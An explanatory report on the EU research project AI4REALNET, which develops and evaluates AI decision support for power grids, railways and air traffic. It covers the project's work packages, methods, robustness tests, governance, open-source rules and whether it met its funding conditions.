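| WP2 | Fundamental AI building blocks | Position paper (D2.1); test version of the AI software |
| WP3 | Human-Centred and Autonomous AI | None listed |
| WP4 | Evaluation and Validation | Evaluation and test protocols (D4.1) |
| WP5 | Communication and exploitation | Communication plan; progress report on communication (D5.3); two exploitation plans (the second is D5.4) |

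The other two are versions of the data management plan. CORDIS lists them without numbers, so it is unclear whether management has its own work package.

WP2's title comes from the position paper. The second periodic report, covering October 2024 to September 2025, calls WP2 "Knowledge-Assisted AI and Transparency", so the report's headings for WP1, WP3 and WP4 may not be the official titles either. The report's public summary leaves out WP5. CORDIS does not name the partners that lead the packages. Politecnico di Milano was responsible for the position paper, but that does not prove it leads WP2.

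### Framework and simulators (WP1)

The other work packages started from the results of WP1. AI4REALNET's *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures* contains the project's conceptual framework and specifies the use cases and the indicators for judging the AI, including its effects on the people who work with it. Deliverable D1.2, *Digital environment*, provided the first version of the simulators.

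The position paper by Mussi and colleagues then put the tasks of all three sectors into one mathematical form, the Markov decision process. At each time step *t*, an agent observes the state of the network, *s*ₜ, and chooses an action, *a*ₜ. The network moves to a new state with a certain probability, and the agent receives a reward, *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The probability and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent has to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward over *H* steps:

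E[*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *R*(*s*_H, *a*_H)]

On a power grid, the state could include the load on every line, an action could be to open a switch, and the reward could fall whenever a line carries too much power. The paper also describes a variant for agents that receive only part of the state, which suits the power-grid use case with missing measurements. The common form lets the partners try the same kinds of algorithm in all three sectors, although an agent trained on power grids would still have to be trained from scratch for railways.

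WP1 continued while the other work packages developed their AI. According to CORDIS, by September 2025 WP1's hypervision tool showed operators the AI's recommendations alongside a view of the network and indicators such as robustness and explainability. By then, the partners had demonstrated the framework in all three sectors. The connectors to the AI agents exchange indicator values in real time.

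### AI methods (WP2 and WP3)

The position paper was also a research plan. Its proposed methods included distributed and hierarchical reinforcement learning, which the second periodic report places under WP2, and inverse reinforcement learning and co-learning, which the report places under WP3.

**WP2** develops the basic methods. By September 2025 it had produced three knowledge-assisted approaches, including distributed and hierarchical agents for power grids and railways. In a hierarchical system, one agent might choose which area of the grid to act on, and another which switch to change there. WP2 also produced "what-if" displays, which help operators understand the possible results of a decision.

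One WP2 agent learned by imitation, using "soft labels", which can give credit to several good actions in a situation, whereas ordinary imitation learning treats only one as correct. This suits a power grid, where different switching actions may relieve the same line. The agent did better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. According to the CORDIS summary, the method also ensures explainability and safety, but a better score is not evidence of either, and the summary gives no figures.

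Another method builds physics into the AI. In AINETUS, a neural network predicts the power on each line from the power that enters and leaves the grid at the substations. Power that flows into a point on the grid must also flow out. The network learns to follow this rule, so it does not need training examples with known answers.

In February 2026, Bessa presented a railway method that combines a planner that finds the best routes with a simpler one. The simpler planner chooses routes according to a weight on each section of track. The software compares the simpler planner's routes with the best ones and adjusts the weights to make them more alike. The method is not part of AINETUS, which covers only power grids.

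**WP3** focuses on how people and AI share decisions. Its researchers have worked on ways to measure the uncertainty in an AI's predictions. One is conformal prediction, which turns a single forecast into a range that should contain the true value with a chosen frequency, such as 90% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the data used to set the range, so it may fail in rare emergencies, when an operator most needs to know how far to trust the AI.

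Other WP3 methods let people set the AI's priorities. One agent takes account of an operator's preferences between conflicting goals. To lay out airspace sectors, the partners use an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many possible layouts, keeps the better ones and produces new ones from them. The operator can intervene to guide the search. The partners have also designed systems in which several agents negotiate with one another while a human "director" supervises them.

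CORDIS lists no deliverables from WP3, so the public evidence of its work is mainly the periodic report and research papers on topics such as inverse reinforcement learning.

### Evaluation (WP4)

WP4 tests what the other packages built. D4.1, the evaluation protocol, defines 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, an average of two per use case. The protocol covers the AI's technical performance, its robustness and safety, and the balance between AI and human control. The partners will produce all their results in two validation campaigns, according to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*.

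To test robustness, the partners built "perturbation agents", programs that imitate cyberattacks and technical failures. In the power-grid version, these programs change the data the AI receives but not the simulated grid itself. If an agent falsifies the reading from one line, a robust AI would still give much the same advice, while a resilient AI might give bad advice at first but would soon recover. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify in detail how to measure robustness, so the method could be useful outside the project.

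The protocol also covers people. Researchers will use InteractiveAI to assess participants' workload, their trust in the AI and their experience of using it.

By September 2025, WP4 had defined its tests and built tools for them, but the public summary gives no results from either campaign. It therefore does not show whether people and AI make better decisions together than either would alone.

### Communication, exploitation and results from 2026 (WP5)

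WP5 publicises the project and plans how its results will be used. AI4REALNET's *Communication and dissemination monitoring phase 1* reviews the publicity work, and its *Exploitation plan and strategy phase 2* explains how the partners want to bring the results to market and keep them in use.

AINETUS is the clearest example so far. Bessa presented it to LF Energy's Technical Advisory Council on 10 February 2026. According to the minutes, the council would vote later (LF Energy, 2026). LF Energy has since accepted AINETUS and lists it at the "Sandbox" stage, its entry level for new projects. According to LF Energy's project page, AINETUS currently focuses on congestion management, and planned additions include voltage control and alarm management. Bessa had scheduled new releases for March and September 2026.

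Researchers have also begun to use a benchmark that carries the project's name. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (November 2026) applies its method to the "AI4RealNet L2RPN Benchmark", where L2RPN refers to the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. A Dutch research grant supported some of the work, so the benchmark is already used in research that AI4REALNET does not fund, or does not fund alone.

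### How the partners reviewed D2.1

The position paper shows how the partners check a deliverable. Four researchers at Politecnico di Milano wrote it, and it acknowledges 20 people from at least 13 other partners. These people include staff from four of the five network operators. The paper acknowledges nobody from the fifth, NAV Portugal, although it has a section on air traffic.

The official reviewers were Bessa and RTE's Antoine Marot. The document history lists only version 1.0, which Politecnico di Milano delivered on 28 June 2024, so it does not show what the reviewers criticised or how the text changed.

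Both reviewers knew the subject well, but neither was independent, because both work for project partners. Bessa is also among the 20 people named in the acknowledgements. This kind of review can catch technical errors and make sure that a report fits the rest of the project, but it is less likely to question assumptions that all the partners share. Journals and conferences have also reviewed some of the project's research. The 2025 article in *iScience*, for example, covers much of the same material as the position paper.

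### Who decides

Bessa's counterpart at the funder is Stefano Foglietta, project officer at the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages grants for the Commission. No general assembly, steering committee or advisory board for AI4REALNET appears in CORDIS or in the ADR Association's summaries of the deliverables.

Under Horizon Europe's standard grant agreement, the coordinator monitors the work and submits deliverables and reports, but is not the other partners' superior. The beneficiaries must make their own arrangements for running the project, normally in a consortium agreement that also covers internal disputes. They can choose their own committees and voting procedures.

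The partners cannot change the grant agreement by themselves. The funder can review the work, with help from outside experts, and reduce the grant if the partners fail to do what they promised.

According to CORDIS, the AI4REALNET partners had to report periodically on how they handled data and on their ethical procedures, as well as on their research results. The first data management plan had to describe the ethical procedures so that an ethics check could take place during the project review, and the second had to update them. CORDIS does not give the outcome of the check.

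The project raises ethical questions because it studies people at work. One of its programs, the Human-Assessment-Module, uses physiological data to estimate a person's cognitive performance and detect stress in real time. This could show researchers when an AI system overloads an operator, but an employer could use the same information to monitor staff. The first data management plan follows the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, so the partners have to decide which data they can share without exposing the people who took part.

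### Rules for open-source work

The partners publish their software on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The project's page there has 40 code repositories. Some, such as Flatland and InteractiveAI, are copies of software that a partner maintains elsewhere.

Outsiders can contribute code to AI4REALNET by following its *How To Contribute to Open-Source* guidelines. A contributor chooses a task, changes a separate copy of the code and submits the changes for review. Automatic tests check the new code, and the contributor updates the documentation. The guidelines also warn against accidentally publishing passwords or access keys and recommend tools that search for them. A separate security document explains how to report security flaws.

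Everyone who takes part must accept AI4REALNET's *Code Of Conduct*. It forbids harassment, personal attacks and the publication of private information, and it also applies to people who represent the project at events or on social media. Maintainers can reject contributions and ban contributors temporarily or permanently. Complaints go to the "Organization Stewards", who investigate them and can issue warnings or expel people. The stewards consider only incidents from the past year. Their contact address is a mailing list at INESC TEC. The code does not explain how to appeal or how complaints about a steward are handled.

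AINETUS now also comes under LF Energy's rules, so no single organisation owns it. Its licence, MPL-2.0, lets companies combine the software with their own closed products, but they must publish their changes to any AINETUS files they distribute. The move gives people outside the consortium a say in the software's future. However, LF Energy and the project are not completely separate, because RTE, one of the main contributors to AINETUS, has a voting representative on the council that considered the proposal.

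### The call's conditions

The Commission's call set conditions for every winning project. The public record supports most of them, but some of the evidence is thin:

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the AI's behaviour to users | Explanation tools in AINETUS; "what-if" displays | Met, at least for power grids |
| State performance in a way others can verify | Open-source simulators and a test protocol, but no campaign results | Partly met |
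| Settle who is accountable | Operators remain accountable | Partly met |
| Use benchmarks and indicators | 62 indicators; a power-grid benchmark | Met |
| Show value on use cases | Six use cases, with 12 test scenarios | In progress |
| Involve social sciences and humanities | Psychology, ethics and philosophy in the framework | Met |
| Cooperate with the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership | Webinar and deliverables with the ADR Association | Met |
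| Share results through the AI-on-demand platform | Project entry without software or data | Unclear |
| Run a pilot on citizen engagement | No deliverable on the subject | Unclear |
| Reach TRL 4 to 5 | Tested components; integration planned at RTE | In progress |

Accountability is hardest to assign when the AI acts by itself. Bessa told LF Energy that "humans remain accountable". That rule is workable when an operator chooses between recommendations, but in automated rail rescheduling the AI could make a harmful decision too quickly for the human supervisor to stop it. The rule does not specify how to divide responsibility for such a decision between the supervisor, the railway and the software's developer.

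The partners have made many results public, but it is unclear whether they have done so through the AI-on-demand platform, as the Commission wanted. The project's entry on the platform describes AI4REALNET and links to its website. The deliverables are on the ADR Association's website, and Adra-e (2025), an EU project that supports the association, has connected the association's online information centre to the platform, so users of the platform may be able to find the deliverables there. The software is freely available on GitHub, so if it is missing from the platform, the main loss would be that some researchers never come across it.

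The evidence is weakest for the citizen pilot. CORDIS reports "community engagement" through open-source releases and workshops under WP2, the package for AI methods, but these activities mainly suit programmers and specialists. The communication reports may include work with the public, but telling passengers or electricity customers about the project would not meet the condition. A pilot could, for example, ask a panel of rail passengers to discuss which trains the software should delay first after a breakdown. The partners have until March 2027 to run such a pilot if they have not already.
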